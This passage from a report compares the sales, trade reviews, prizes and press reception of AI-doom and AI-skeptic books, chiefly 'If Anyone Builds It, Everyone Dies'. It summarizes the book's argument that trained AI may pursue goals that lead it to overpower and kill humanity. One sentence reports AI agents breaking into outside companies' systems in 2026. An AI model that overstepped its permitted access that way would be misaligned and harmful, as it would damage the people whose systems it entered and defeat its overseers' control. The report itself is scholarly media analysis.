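The following week it sold fewer than 3,694 hardcovers, the number sold by the last book in Publishers Weekly's top 25, so its sales fell by at least 30% and possibly much more.

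The preorder figure fits this pattern. Before publication, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What are we doing about the MIRI book inbound?*, reported from a question session that the book had about 5,000 preorders and that 20,000 more would make it a number one bestseller. The bestseller estimate was optimistic, because Matthew McConaughey's new book sold 37,030 copies the week the MIRI book came out and only placed second at Publishers Weekly. If all 5,000 preorders were for American hardcovers, they made up most of the first week's sales. But the post doesn't give the formats or countries, and more orders may have come in before release. Its writer had ordered 50 copies for Mox, a community space that planned to host Soares for a signing, so there were fewer buyers than copies.

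Barrat's *The Intelligence Explosion* did worse. It was not in the top 25 for the week to 6 September, when the last-placed book sold 2,530 copies. If Barrat's book came out that week, it sold less than half as many copies in its first week as *If Anyone Builds It*.

### The public figures

| Title | Figure | What it covers | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | About 5,000 | Preorders, formats and countries not stated | Before publication in September 2025 | *What are we doing about the MIRI book inbound?* |
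| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | About 5,400 to 8,000 (estimate) | US hardcovers, first week | Week to 20 September 2025 | Calculated from Publishers Weekly |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Fewer than 3,694 | US hardcovers, second week | Week to 27 September 2025 | Publishers Weekly |
| *The Intelligence Explosion* | Fewer than 2,530 | US hardcovers, one week | Week to 6 September 2025 | Publishers Weekly |
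| *Obsolete* | None found | — | — | — |
| *AI Snake Oil* | None found | — | — | — |
| *More Everything Forever* | None found | — | — | — |
| *The AI Con* | None found | — | — | — |
| *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* | None found | — | — | — |
| *Empire of AI* and *The Nerd Reich* | None found | — | — | — |
| *Taming Silicon Valley*, *The God Test* and *The AGI Chronicles* | None found | — | — | — |

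The blanks don't mean that the skeptical books sold badly. In the week to 19 April 2025, shortly before *More Everything Forever* and *The AI Con* came out, the last title in the top 25 sold 3,348 copies, according to Publishers Weekly (2025). A skeptical book could have sold 3,000 copies in its first week, more than most new books sell in a year, without its sales being published.

Weekly lists are especially unhelpful for *AI Snake Oil*, which its authors promoted for use in courses. McLean says about 70% of all book sales come from the backlist (titles that are no longer new), and nobody outside Princeton University Press can tell how many copies the book has sold as a backlist title.

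### A forecast of first-year sales

The only public estimate of total sales for *If Anyone Builds It* comes from a prediction market, where people bet on an outcome and the prices show how likely they think it is. Bettors on Manifold's *How many copies of Yudkowsky and Soares' book will be sold* used play money to predict worldwide sales in the first year. In a February 2026 snapshot, the market gave a 78% chance to sales of 20,000 to 99,999 copies, 18% to 100,000 to 499,999, and 0.3% to fewer than 20,000.

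The page also displays an "expected" figure of 201,991 copies, which is misleading because the most likely outcome was always well under 100,000. The figure is an average over all possible outcomes, and a few very unlikely ones raise it. The three ranges above a million copies have a combined probability of 2%, yet they add at least 54,000 copies to the average. One commenter explained that traders leave these probabilities too high because a bet that a book won't sell five million copies ties up money for months and pays almost nothing.

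The forecast isn't independent evidence of sales, since the traders had little more information than the public did. One of them cited a range of 30,000 to 100,000 from Google's chatbot Gemini, and the sales ranges in the Forum post with the preorder figure also came from a chatbot. The traders' confidence that the book would pass 20,000 is still reasonable, because it may have sold close to 10,000 American hardcovers in two weeks, not counting e-books, audiobooks, the British edition or Christmas sales.

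There seems to be no published total that would settle the market. Even if there were, the answer could depend on the market's rules. The market was due to close in May 2026, four months before the book's first year ended, and commenters asked whether e-books and free copies would count. The question about free copies took on practical importance in September 2026, when a giveaway offered 1,000 copies of the e-book. Giveaways get a book to more people, but they aren't sales, and BookScan wouldn't record them.

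### Estimating sales from ratings

When sales figures are secret, people often estimate them from the number of reader ratings, assuming that a fairly stable share of buyers leaves one. A commenter on Manifold used a rule of thumb of 10 to 20 copies sold per Goodreads rating. Soares's earlier book, *Replacing Guilt*, had 253 ratings, which would imply sales of about 2,500 to 5,000 copies. The commenter thought even that was too high, because Soares's readers come largely from the rationalist community, an online movement that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing and whose members are unusually keen to review books.

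Apple Books allows a comparison between the two groups. Its page for Yudkowsky and Soares's book showed 78 ratings in February 2026 and the same number in October. Its page for *The AI Con*, which reprints the review from Publishers Weekly, showed 10 in June. Since the first count didn't change between February and October, it is fair to set the two side by side, and the ratio is 7.8 to 1. (A count that stands still for eight months may also mean that Apple seldom updates it.)

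Turning this into copies requires a book with both a known sales total and a known number of Apple ratings, and none of the obvious candidates has both. The commenter's sales figures for two earlier AI books, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, were 50,000 to 100,000 in the first year, but without a source. The least bad option is to use *If Anyone Builds It* itself and assume that the market's favored range was right:

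- If it sold 20,000 copies, each Apple rating stands for about 256 copies, and the 10 ratings for *The AI Con* imply about 2,600.
- If it sold 100,000 copies, each rating stands for about 1,280, and *The AI Con* sold about 12,800.

With only ten ratings, a few more or fewer could easily have made the ratio 4 to 1 or 15 to 1, which widens the estimate for *The AI Con* to between 1,300 and 25,000 copies. That range is too wide to be much use as a sales figure, but the evidence that *If Anyone Builds It* sold more copies is stronger. For the two books to have sold equally, readers of *If Anyone Builds It* would have to be about eight times as likely to leave a rating as readers of *The AI Con*, or four times if chance had exaggerated the gap.

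People who think a book could help save the world have a reason to give it five stars in public, so they are probably more likely to rate it, though eight times as likely seems a lot. MIRI asked for reviews on Amazon and Goodreads, so the Apple count may be less inflated than the counts on those sites. Estimating sales from ratings can go far wrong when a book has devoted readers. Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which is fan fiction and free online, had 17,937 ratings on Goodreads when the commenter looked. The rule of thumb would give it sales of at least 179,000, but it has no ordinary sales.

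A multiplier based on one site's ratings doesn't work on another's. The Goodreads rule, applied to Apple's 78 ratings, gives total sales of 780 to 1,560 copies for *If Anyone Builds It*, far fewer than the book sold in its first five days.

*The AI Con* came out four months before *If Anyone Builds It*, so it had longer to collect ratings. Its price should also have helped, since by June 2026 the e-book cost $1.99 and *If Anyone Builds It* cost $13.99. It still had so few ratings that it's more likely to have sold fewer copies, at least on Apple.

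Soon after publication, a book's Amazon review count can understate its sales. In the LessWrong discussion *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, one reader wondered how a bestseller could have so few Amazon reviews. This is probably because a book with many preorders sells thousands of copies before most of its buyers have had time to finish it.

### Editions, discounts and translations

Books get cheaper as they age, so later sales tend to bring in less money than early ones. By January 2026, four months after publication, Barnes & Noble was selling the $30 hardcover of *If Anyone Builds It*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, for $15. It had also halved the price of *Superagency*, Reid Hoffman's optimistic book about AI, so the discount doesn't show that *If Anyone Builds It* in particular had stopped selling. In the summer of 2026, the University of Lancashire's shop was offering the £22 British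 hardback of *If Anyone Builds It* for £17.60.

The cut to $1.99 for *The AI Con* is much deeper. Publishers often drop an e-book to that price briefly, hoping that a burst of sales will get people talking about it. Such a promotion can add thousands of readers but little income, and none of those sales would appear in BookScan.

Sales are further divided between hardcovers and paperbacks. American publishers usually release the paperback about a year after the hardcover, as Princeton did with *AI Snake Oil*. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* came out as a $32 hardcover in May 2025 and as a paperback on 19 May 2026, according to Books n Things Warehouse. *If Anyone Builds It* is a partial exception, since momox books lists a Hachette paperback dated 16 September 2025, the same day as the American hardcover. That paperback was probably an export edition for countries where shops prefer paperbacks.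 If so, the American figures don't include its sales.

Translations could eventually matter more than the sales covered so far. According to MIRI, *If Anyone Builds It* was out in Spanish, Italian and Bulgarian by March 2026. Dutch, Brazilian Portuguese and Japanese editions had release dates that spring, and MIRI expected German and Mandarin editions later in the year. Foreign publishers buy translation rights when they expect a book to sell, so the number of translations shows that they were optimistic. There are no public sales figures for the translations. MIRI asked readers who knew people with an audience in those countries to help promote them.

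### The market for nonfiction

The books of 2025 came out in a poor year for adult nonfiction. Print sales in the category fell 3.1% in the first half of the year, to 126.2 million copies, according to Publishers Weekly (2025). Mel Robbins's *The Let Them Theory* accounted for 1.76 million of those, and without it the fall would have been 4.4%. General nonfiction, the subcategory that includes many books on current affairs, fell 9.9%.

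That hurt *More Everything Forever* and *The AI Con* directly, since both came out in that half-year, and *If Anyone Builds It* came out soon afterward. The market was better for books published in 2026. Bransford (2026), in *Book sales are booming (This week in books)*, cites a Publishers Weekly report that publishing sales rose 6.4% in the first nine months of the year. That figure covers the whole industry, so nonfiction may have done better or worse. A market change of a few percent is far too small to explain a sales gap like the one between *If Anyone Builds It* and *The Intelligence Explosion*.

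### What the books earned

The only public statement about earnings is MIRI's remark that *If Anyone Builds It* lost money. That would be true at almost any plausible level of sales, so it isn't evidence that the book sold poorly. American publishers commonly pay authors 10% of the list price on the first 5,000 hardcovers, 12.5% on the next 5,000 and 15% after that. At those rates, royalties on a $30 book would be about $79,000 for 20,000 copies and $440,000 for 100,000. The terms of Yudkowsky and Soares's contract aren't public, and royalties on discounted copies and e-books are usually lower. MIRI expected to spend about $3.2 million on outreach in 2026, so even the royalties on 100,000 hardcovers would have covered less than two months of it.

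The skeptical authors don't appear to have published their earnings. They usually get a quarter of what the publisher receives for an e-book, so each $1.99 copy of *The AI Con* would bring Bender and Hanna less than 50 cents between them.

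## Trade reviews, prizes and best-of-year lists

*AI Snake Oil*, *More Everything Forever*, *The AI Con* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* each got favorable trade reviews, including at least one starred review. Prize judges and the editors of annual lists honored both skeptical and doom books, so the skeptical books did much better with them than on the bestseller lists. The biggest prize went to Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, which belongs to neither group.

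### What trade reviews are for

Trade reviewers write for the people who order books for shops and libraries. A library buyer chooses among thousands of forthcoming titles and can read almost none of them, so the reviews appear before publication and mostly summarize the books. Publishers Weekly gives a book about 200 words and Kirkus Reviews a little under 300. Neither magazine normally names the reviewer, who is more likely to be a generalist than an AI researcher.

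Kirkus Reviews (2025) posted its review of *The AI Con* online on 15 February, three months before publication, and printed it a month later. Booklist and Library Journal followed in April, according to the bookseller Biblio. Kirkus reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It* on 1 July 2025 and Publishers Weekly reviewed it on 21 July, according to a bookshop's listing. That was about two months before the book came out, and shops could still change their first orders then.

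Trade reviewers work from advance copies and early catalog information, and some details later change. Kirkus gave the publication date of *If Anyone Builds It* as 30 September, two weeks after the actual date. Publishers Weekly printed the subtitle as "Why Superhuman AI Will Kill Us All", but the finished book has "Would", which makes the deaths conditional on someone building the AI.

A star helps buyers who don't have time to read even the short reviews. Kirkus says its star marks books of "exceptional merit". When *AI Snake Oil* got one, Arvind Narayanan, posting as randomwalker, wrote that "we're told" it "is rare and kind of a big deal". Publishers keep telling librarians about stars for months. McManus (2025) collected recent starred reviews for Penguin Random House's library site in *Starred Reviews for Sarah MacLean, Ron Chernow, Kyra Davis Lurie, Greg Grandin* and promised that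 "your patrons will want to read" the books.

Trade reviews are also more independent than jacket praise, which publishers solicit, often from an author's allies. Narayanan and Cory Doctorow recommend *More Everything Forever* on the publisher's page for Becker, and Hao recommends *The AI Con* on its authors' website.

### The verdicts

Of the ten reviews of the four books, seven are about skeptical books and three are about *If Anyone Builds It*. Kirkus's review of Becker and Booklist's review of Yudkowsky and Soares add little to the comparison beyond a star and a verdict. Booklist also reviewed *The AI Con* in its 1 April 2025 issue. Bender and Hanna advertise a star from Library Journal on their website's *Reviews* page but don't quote the Booklist review there, so Booklist probably didn't give the book a star.

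In the table, a dash means that there is no sign of a star or a reservation.

| Book | Magazine | Star | Words used | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Snake Oil* | Publishers Weekly | — | "capable examination" | Repeats criticisms made in other books |
| *AI Snake Oil* | Kirkus Reviews | Yes | "highly useful advice" | — |
| *More Everything Forever* | Publishers Weekly | — | "searing takedown" | — |
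| *More Everything Forever* | Kirkus Reviews | Yes | "important and sober investigation" | — |
| *The AI Con* | Publishers Weekly | — | "scathing takedown" | Can read like a string of anecdotes |
| *The AI Con* | Kirkus Reviews | — | "refreshingly contrarian" | — |
| *The AI Con* | Library Journal | Yes | "thorough, witty, and accessible" | — |
| *If Anyone Builds It* | Publishers Weekly | — | "frightening warning" | Uneven parables and few opposing views |
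| *If Anyone Builds It* | Kirkus Reviews | — | "timely and terrifying" | Some scenarios seem extreme or unrealistic |
| *If Anyone Builds It* | Booklist | Yes | "fire alarm" | — |

No trade reviewer panned any of the books, partly because a magazine that reviews thousands of titles has little reason to spend 200 words attacking a minor one. Small differences in the wording of the reviews therefore matter.

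### The four reviews in Publishers Weekly

Publishers Weekly reviewed all four books in the same format, which makes its reviews the easiest to compare. In June 2024, its reviewer called *AI Snake Oil* a "solid overview of AI's defects" but found much of it familiar, since other critics of AI had already written about racial bias in facial recognition and the terrible working conditions of data annotators, who label the examples that AI systems learn from. The reviewer concluded that the book "may not break new ground, but it gets the job done".

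*The AI Con* came out eight months later and covers some of the same ground. Its reviewer complained that it "sometimes risks devolving into an undigested series of anecdotes", though not that it was unoriginal, and still thought Bender and Hanna had driven home "the troubling ways in which the technology is transforming society". The book says AI is mostly hype, but one example in the review shows how software that is bad at writing scripts can still give employers an excuse to cut pay. Before the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023, film studios planned to pay screenwriters a lower rate for "rewriting" AI scripts, even when the writers had to change so much that the result was effectively new.

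The magazine's reviewer complained that some of the parables and analogies in *If Anyone Builds It* work better than others, and that Yudkowsky and Soares present "precious few opposing viewpoints", although some experts disagree with them. The reviewer still concluded that the warning "deserves to be reckoned with", but did not say that the argument is right.

This is the only one of the magazine's four reviews that mentions experts who disagree with the authors. The reviewer of *The AI Con* could have done the same, since many AI researchers think language models are far more capable than Bender and Hanna allow. That reviewer comes closest to a caution in remarking that "AI skeptics will find plenty of fodder", which implies the book is for people who already agree with it. A librarian who relied on these two reviews would learn that the doom position is disputed but might not realize that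 the skeptical position is too.

There is a reasonable case for treating the two books differently. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that everyone will die, and propose treaties and legal limits on how many AI chips anyone may link together. That prediction and those proposals require more support than the claim that companies exaggerate. Bender and Hanna also have to describe the companies' claims to debunk them, so their readers see at least some of the other side's argument.

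Becker's *More Everything Forever* got the most favorable of the four reviews, with no reservations. Apart from the subtitle, the review never mentions AI. It covers Elon Musk's plans for Mars, the philosophy of longtermism (which puts great weight on the welfare of future generations) and Ray Kurzweil's prediction that computers will recreate human consciousness by 2045. A bookshop buyer would have taken it for a book about billionaires, which again shows how close it is to the company-critique group.

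### Whether reviewers judged the arguments

The reviewers judged the arguments, but mostly endorsed the more cautious claims. Kirkus's reviewer found Yudkowsky and Soares persuasive in arguing "that the risks are elevated and time is short." Those claims are much weaker than the one in the book's title. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could accept both and still reject the book's conclusion. The reviewer specifically called only one part of the book's proposed solution unrealistic, the hope that world leaders will agree on the problem and cooperate to solve it.

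Kirkus Reviews was similarly careful about *AI Snake Oil*. Its reviewer wrote that Narayanan and Kapoor "argue convincingly" for human oversight whenever an AI system makes decisions about individuals, even if it costs more, a position few readers would oppose. The reviewer did not endorse the bolder claim that much predictive AI doesn't work and may never work, but did agree that developers are often too optimistic.

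Library Journal went furthest in presenting a book's claims as its own. Its review of *The AI Con* opens with "AI is just a marketing term", stated as fact without attributing it to Bender and Hanna. The reviewer had evidently accepted the book's main argument. No trade reviewer of *If Anyone Builds It* stated as fact that superintelligence would kill everyone, though Kirkus came fairly close with its closing line about "the galloping havoc AI could unleash".

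A few months earlier, Kirkus Reviews had taken a different tone, opening its review of *The AI Con* with "The bots probably aren't going to kill you". The magazine uses many reviewers and doesn't ask them to agree, and the reviewer of each book mostly adopted its outlook. Favorable trade reviews of two incompatible books are therefore weak evidence for either argument.

Trade reviews aren't always a reliable guide to what is in a book. According to Publishers Weekly, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the errors of generative AI undercut "any hoped-for efficiency gains". The review cites the news site CNET, whose AI-written articles turned out to contain mistakes. According to Kirkus, they see "great advantages" in generative AI, think these outweigh the problems, and save their real criticism for predictive AI. A library buyer who saw only one of these reviews would have had a very different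 idea of how skeptical the book is from a buyer who saw only the other. The publisher's description, which acknowledges "the potential of some AI, such as ChatGPT", is closer to Kirkus.

### How reviewers framed the two groups

Reviewers presented *If Anyone Builds It* as a warning, mostly using words about fear or urgency. They treated *The AI Con* and *More Everything Forever* as attacks, with adjectives such as "scathing", "searing" and "biting". *AI Snake Oil* came across as a consumer guide. Kirkus recommended it to anyone who works with AI or is affected by it, "i.e., nearly everyone", a much wider audience than the AI skeptics Publishers Weekly had in mind for *The AI Con*.

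Some of the reviewers' wording may have come from the publishers. Publishers Weekly called *If Anyone Builds It* an "urgent clarion call", and the publisher's description calls it a "clarion call for humanity". The publisher's description of *The AI Con* includes the phrase "sharp, witty, and wide-ranging take-down". Publishers Weekly then called the book a takedown, and Library Journal called it witty. Publishers usually send a description with the advance copy, so a reviewer could easily pick up a word or two from it. But "takedown" is a stock word in reviewing, and Publishers Weekly also used it for Becker's book, whose description doesn't include it.

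The two groups got about equally warm reviews. The skeptical books earned stars in three of seven reviews and *If Anyone Builds It* in one of three, which is no real difference with so few reviews. Reviewers criticized the skeptics for being unoriginal or badly organized, and Yudkowsky and Soares for one-sidedness, extreme scenarios and their parables. All three doom reviews cover the same book, so these complaints might reflect how reviewers treat doom books or might just describe this one fairly.

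The public mostly sees these reviews after publishers have edited them. Penguin, which sells *If Anyone Builds It* in Australia, joins the first and last phrases of the Publishers Weekly review with an ellipsis, which cuts the comments about the parables and the missing opponents. *The AI Con*'s website likewise cuts the remark about anecdotes from the review it quotes. Both quotations are accurate, but they make the reviews look more enthusiastic than they were.

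Trade reviews don't explain why *If Anyone Builds It* seems to have outsold *The AI Con*. Each book received one starred review, and Booklist posted the one for *If Anyone Builds It* on 2 September 2025, two weeks before publication, which was probably too late to affect many first orders.

### Prizes and annual lists

Prize judges and the editors of best-of-year lists choose books they think are good, whereas bestseller lists measure sales. They usually work alone or in small groups, and they may care more about a book's research or style than whether its prediction is right. The National Book Critics Circle is an association of American reviewers whose board votes on its awards. Booklist's editors choose their favorites from the books the magazine reviewed that year. The Swiss company getAbstract sells summaries of business books, so its judges presumably look for something a manager could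 use.

The table gives the honors for the four books and for *Empire of AI*.

| Book | Group | Honor | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Snake Oil* | Skeptical | getAbstract International Book Award, shortlisted for Business Impact | Distributor |
| *AI Snake Oil* | Skeptical | Three best-of-year lists | Authors |
| *More Everything Forever* | Skeptical | Kirkus, best science and technology books of 2025 | Kirkus |
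| *More Everything Forever* | Skeptical | Best of the year in Science News, The Conversation and Scientific American | Publisher |
| *The AI Con* | Skeptical | None found | — |
| *If Anyone Builds It* | Doom | The New Yorker, best books of 2025 | The New Yorker |
| *If Anyone Builds It* | Doom | The Guardian, best science and nature books of 2025 | The Guardian |
| *If Anyone Builds It* | Doom | Booklist Editors' Choice, 2025 | Retailer |
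| *If Anyone Builds It* | Doom | AARP, favorite books of 2025 | AARP |
| *If Anyone Builds It* | Doom | Audible, best of the year | MIRI |
| *Empire of AI* | Company-critique | National Book Critics Circle Award for Nonfiction, winner | Publisher |
| *Empire of AI* | Company-critique | New York Times Notable Book; best of the year in Smithsonian and Scientific American | Publisher |

For several of these honors, the source is a company selling the book. The Critics Circle award is reported on the publisher's page for Hao, the getAbstract shortlisting by Ingram Academic, and the Editors' Choice on the Barnes & Noble page for Yudkowsky and Soares. The claims are very likely true, because the organizations announce their choices publicly and a false claim would be easy to catch.

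The honors for *If Anyone Builds It* vary in how much they mean. The New Yorker adds books to its list throughout the year, and the page was still called "The Best Books of the Year So Far" in October 2025, when it already included Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The Guardian's choice came in December from a single critic, Anjana Ahuja, who gave an opinion on the argument, calling the book "surprisingly readable and chillingly plausible". Audible, whose choice MIRI mentioned to its supporters, sells audiobooks and benefits when its picks sell well. AARP, an organization for older Americans, listed the book next to an Ocean Vuong novel that Oprah Winfrey had picked for her book club. Whoever compiled that list evidently thought that extinction by AI would interest ordinary readers.

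*More Everything Forever* did about as well with editors as *If Anyone Builds It*, although it isn't known to have made a bestseller list. Kirkus Reviews' page for its *Best Science & Tech Books of 2025* shows Becker's book but not *If Anyone Builds It*. The page also includes Mary Roach's *Replaceable You*, which entered the Times hardcover list in the same week as *If Anyone Builds It*, and both left after a week, so editors don't avoid books that sell.

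Surprisingly, *The AI Con* probably didn't win a major prize or a place on a major annual list, since Bender and Hanna would surely have mentioned one. Its website quotes thirteen publications, including *Nature* and *Science*, and thirteen well-known admirers, including the musician Brian Eno. Given the book's good reviews, its quality is unlikely to be the reason. The book came out three weeks after Becker's and a week before Hao's, and an editor with room for one or two critical books about the technology industry had to leave something out. According to the publishers, *Scientific American* picked Becker and Hao.

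Other judges passed over all of these books. Publishers Weekly's 2025 nonfiction list of 25 titles includes none of them, though it does include Jacob Silverman's *Gilded Rage*, about the radicalization of Silicon Valley billionaires. The magazine's reviews director, Adams (2025), put a book about AI by Vauhini Vara in the overall top ten and praised its "deeply humane reckoning with the possibilities and limitations of AI". Vara had appeared with Bender and Hanna at their launch, but her book isn't in either group. Five Books' *The Best Nonfiction Books of 2025* lists six books for the Financial Times business book award, including Stephen Witt's *The Thinking Machine*, about the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, but none of the books compared here.

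Judges seem to have preferred books that report on people and companies to books that argue about what AI can do. *Empire of AI* is the clearest example. Its subject probably helped, because a jury can reward Hao's reporting on OpenAI without deciding whether superintelligence is possible. A prize for Yudkowsky and Soares, or for Bender and Hanna, would look a little like taking a side.

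## Newspaper and magazine reviews of the doom books

Newspaper and magazine critics disagreed about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* much more than the trade reviewers had. At least twelve critics who weren't already involved in the debate about AI reviewed it between late August and late October 2025. Four recommended it, five were hostile and three were mixed. Becker, Marcus and others who were already involved also reviewed it, mostly unfavorably. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into outside companies' systems. The few critics who wrote about the book after that took some of its premises more seriously, but they didn't accept its conclusion.

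### The verdicts

The New York Times ran its review on 27 August, three weeks before the book came out. Stephen Marche, who reviewed it together with *The AI Con*, likened it to a Scientology manual. He complained that reading it felt like being stuck with tiresome undergraduates who had just tried magic mushrooms. David Shariatmadari, The Guardian's nonfiction books editor, found it "as clear as its conclusions are hard to swallow" and thought anyone who cares about the future should read it. The two reviewers seem to have disagreed partly about whom the book is for, since Marche's comparison suggests an audience of existing believers, while Shariatmadari read the book as an argument that an outsider could follow.

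Tom Whipple, science editor of The Times of London, found the authors' claims credible and hoped they were wrong, but could see no way to avoid the predicted outcome. Kevin Canfield recommended the book in the San Francisco Chronicle for its powerful arguments. Paul Wood called it important in *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence*, an essay for The Spectator's American edition.

Among the hostile reviewers, Jacob Aron of New Scientist called the argument "fatally flawed", and Grace Byron of the Washington Post wrote that the book felt like the work of "two aggrieved patriarchs tired of being ignored". The British edition of The Spectator disagreed with the American one. Ball (2025) wrote in its review, *The end is nigh*, that the book hadn't convinced him the end was near, though reading it sometimes made him think he would welcome it. In the New Statesman, Watkins (2025) called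 it "not a serious book" in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*.

Three critics had mixed views. Steven Levy of Wired thought the scenarios "too bizarre to be true" but couldn't be sure they were wrong. Ian Leslie, in The Observer, enjoyed the book but didn't believe it. In *Book of the Day*, for the New Zealand Listener, McLauchlan (2025) set out the objections, gave the authors' likely answer, and ended by asking how many chances readers want to take with the future of the species.

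In the table, a dash means that there is no known objection to a particular step of the argument.

| Critic | Outlet | Date in 2025 | Verdict | Presents the book as | Step disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marche | New York Times | 27 August | Hostile | A cult's text | — |
| Canfield | San Francisco Chronicle | 2 September | Favorable | A warning | — |
| Levy | Wired | 5 September | Mixed | The belief of the "doomers" | The extinction scenarios and the remedy |
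| Aron | New Scientist | 8 September | Hostile | A readable mistake | That AI will kill everyone |
| Whipple | The Times | 13 September | Favorable | A warning that reads like a thriller | — |
| Shariatmadari | The Guardian | 22 September | Favorable | An argument everyone should read | — |
| Byron | Washington Post | 28 September | Hostile | A polemic | The remedy, as too vague |
| Leslie | The Observer | 28 September | Mixed | An entertaining apocalypse | That superintelligence is near, or likely to be lethal |
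| Wood | The Spectator, US edition | 29 September | Favorable | A warning | — |
| Ball | The Spectator, UK edition | 18 October | Hostile | Bad science fiction and worse geopolitics | The route to superintelligence, and the remedy |
| McLauchlan | New Zealand Listener | 21 October | Mixed, leaning favorable | A warning from Silicon Valley's fringe | That disaster is certain |
| Watkins | New Statesman | 28 October | Hostile | A symptom of a subculture and of one man's fear of death | — |

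MIRI told its donors that journalists' reactions were "often polarized", with some calling the book essential reading and others dismissing it. Nine of the twelve reviews fit that description. The critics were less divided over the writing. Aron called the book "extremely readable" but rejected its argument, and Leslie found it "a lot of fun" for a book about human extinction. Marche and Ball disliked both the writing and the argument.

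A publication's politics didn't predict its verdict. The Guardian and the New Statesman, both on the left, disagreed, and so did the two editions of The Spectator, a conservative magazine, in reviews published within three weeks of each other. Knowledge of science didn't predict the verdict either, since Whipple and Aron both cover science for a living and disagreed.

MIRI's examples of coverage were more favorable than its summary. It named The Guardian, Business Insider, The Times, Bloomberg and The Conversation, but not the New York Times, the Washington Post or New Scientist. Michael Noetel, an associate professor, reviewed the book for The Conversation alongside Hao's *Empire of AI*. The University of Queensland's *If we don’t control the AI industry* (2025) summarizes his review as a warning about the gap between what AI companies want and what happens if they lose control. Reviewing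 the two books together makes the doom book part of a complaint about companies, which general readers may accept more easily than a prediction about superintelligence.

### The authors and their circle

Watkins gives the most space to personalities. Only one of his seventeen paragraphs sets out the book's argument. The rest are mainly about Yudkowsky's childhood, his admirers in Silicon Valley, his *Harry Potter* fan fiction and the death of his nineteen-year-old brother in 2004, followed by a long comparison with the philosopher Simone Weil. Watkins concludes that Yudkowsky has been writing against death all along. He may be right, but fearing death wouldn't make Yudkowsky wrong about what will cause it. Watkins admits he can't say whether AI will one day kill everyone, so his review mostly judges the author rather than the argument.

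Ball spends two of his nine paragraphs on Yudkowsky's influence. He says the fan fiction inspired both an executive in Sam Bankman-Fried's collapsed cryptocurrency business and "Ziz", whose followers prosecutors and journalists have linked to several killings. McLauchlan opens by describing Yudkowsky as a bright light among Silicon Valley's "druids, fascists, Buddhists, vegans". But a critic could find the authors odd and still believe them. Wood describes Yudkowsky's glittering gold top hat and recounts how users of LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, had nightmares about a future AI torturing anyone who hadn't helped to build it. His point is that people once considered all talk of AI safety "weird" and no longer do.

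Much of the coverage uses religious language. Kevin Roose's New York Times profile of Yudkowsky used the label "prophet of doom", Wood calls him "the leading prophet of AI doom", and the New Statesman's headline uses "guru". Kraus (2025) begins *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for Lawfare, with Yudkowsky's post of 1 April 2022, which announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy, supposedly as a joke. Yudkowsky invites this treatment, but it encourages readers to ask whether they trust him instead of whether AI developers can choose a system's goals. The coverage barely mentions Soares. Watkins credits him only with curbing Yudkowsky's wordiness. The main exceptions are Wood, who interviewed him, and broadcasters such as Good Morning America (2025), which quoted his description of chatbots as "a stepping stone".

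Two reviewers noticed that the book plays down its authors' wider beliefs, and drew opposite conclusions. Watkins thinks the book makes Yudkowsky look respectable to people browsing in airport bookshops by leaving out his stranger opinions and friends. The magazine Arc points to the authors' transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to remake themselves. According to Arc, they think creating a safe superintelligence would eventually be good, perhaps once humans have reengineered themselves to be smarter, but keep quiet about this to build a broad coalition. Arc's reviewer rejects transhumanism but still advises readers not to dismiss the authors.

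### Does the argument skip steps?

Ball agrees that AI has advanced faster than people expected and that nobody fully understands how current models reason. But he complains that the book jumps to how easily a far more advanced AI could kill everyone. He thinks it doesn't explain how today's systems would lead to such an AI, why safeguards would fail, or why the AI would kill people at all.

That is partly unfair. In the third and fourth chapters, "Learning to Want" and "You Don't Get What You Train For", Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers can't simply train an AI to be safe. A system that pursues goals does better on most tasks, they argue, so training tends to produce such systems. But training rewards behavior, and many different goals can produce the same good behavior while the AI is still weak. They therefore think the chance that the AI ends up with goals that suit humans is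 tiny. Almost any other goal requires energy and materials, which people are also using. Ball doesn't say which of these steps he thinks is wrong.

He is more convincing about the route to superintelligence. The book's central claim begins with "if", so it could be true even if nobody builds such a system for a century. But Yudkowsky and Soares also want governments to stop the work now, and their case for that depends on superintelligence being reasonably close. Leslie raised the same doubt in The Observer.

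The most detailed rebuttal was *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, in the libertarian magazine Reason. The table omits it because it is as much a policy argument as a review. The book defines intelligence as predicting and steering the world. The reviewer objects that this definition assumes the conclusion, since anything intelligent must then be trying to change the world. An economist can understand a market without directing it, and Google Maps can predict a traffic jam without clearing it.

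In the book's online supplement, the authors reply that prediction and steering blend together, because an AI would have to run experiments to predict some things well, and running experiments means acting. Reason's reviewer answers that this only shows that systems unable to act can't make certain predictions. That seems right, and it defeats any attempt to prove by definition that a good predictor will have goals. It doesn't defeat the argument from training, which is about what developers are likely to produce when they reward success.

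The review says that language models "have no ability to act in the world", and that the parts of AI agents that set goals and make plans are conventional, interpretable software. This argument was weak when the review appeared and is weaker now. Developers also train the models themselves to carry out long tasks, so much of the planning happens inside the models, which nobody fully understands.

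Reason also argues that markets, societies and ecosystems are too complex for even a superintelligence to predict, so it could never fully control them. The book's comparison with chess suggests that a superintelligence could defeat humanity without predicting everything, as long as it planned better than humans. The chess program Stockfish can't calculate every possible game, but it beats every human because it calculates better than they do.

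McLauchlan lists several more doubts. Progress might stall, the cost of larger models might restrain their makers, or safety researchers might find methods that work. His favorite is that the night sky is full of stars. If civilizations usually build a superintelligence that consumes everything, he reasons, alien machines should have darkened some of those stars by capturing their energy. McLauchlan expects Yudkowsky to dismiss all these doubts as motivated reasoning, which isn't much of an answer. A better reply to the point about stars is that civilizations may be too rare for any to be within sight.

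Levy engaged with the argument less than any of these critics, at least in his conclusion, and he was open about this, introducing his doubts with the words "My gut tells me."

### Parables and science fiction

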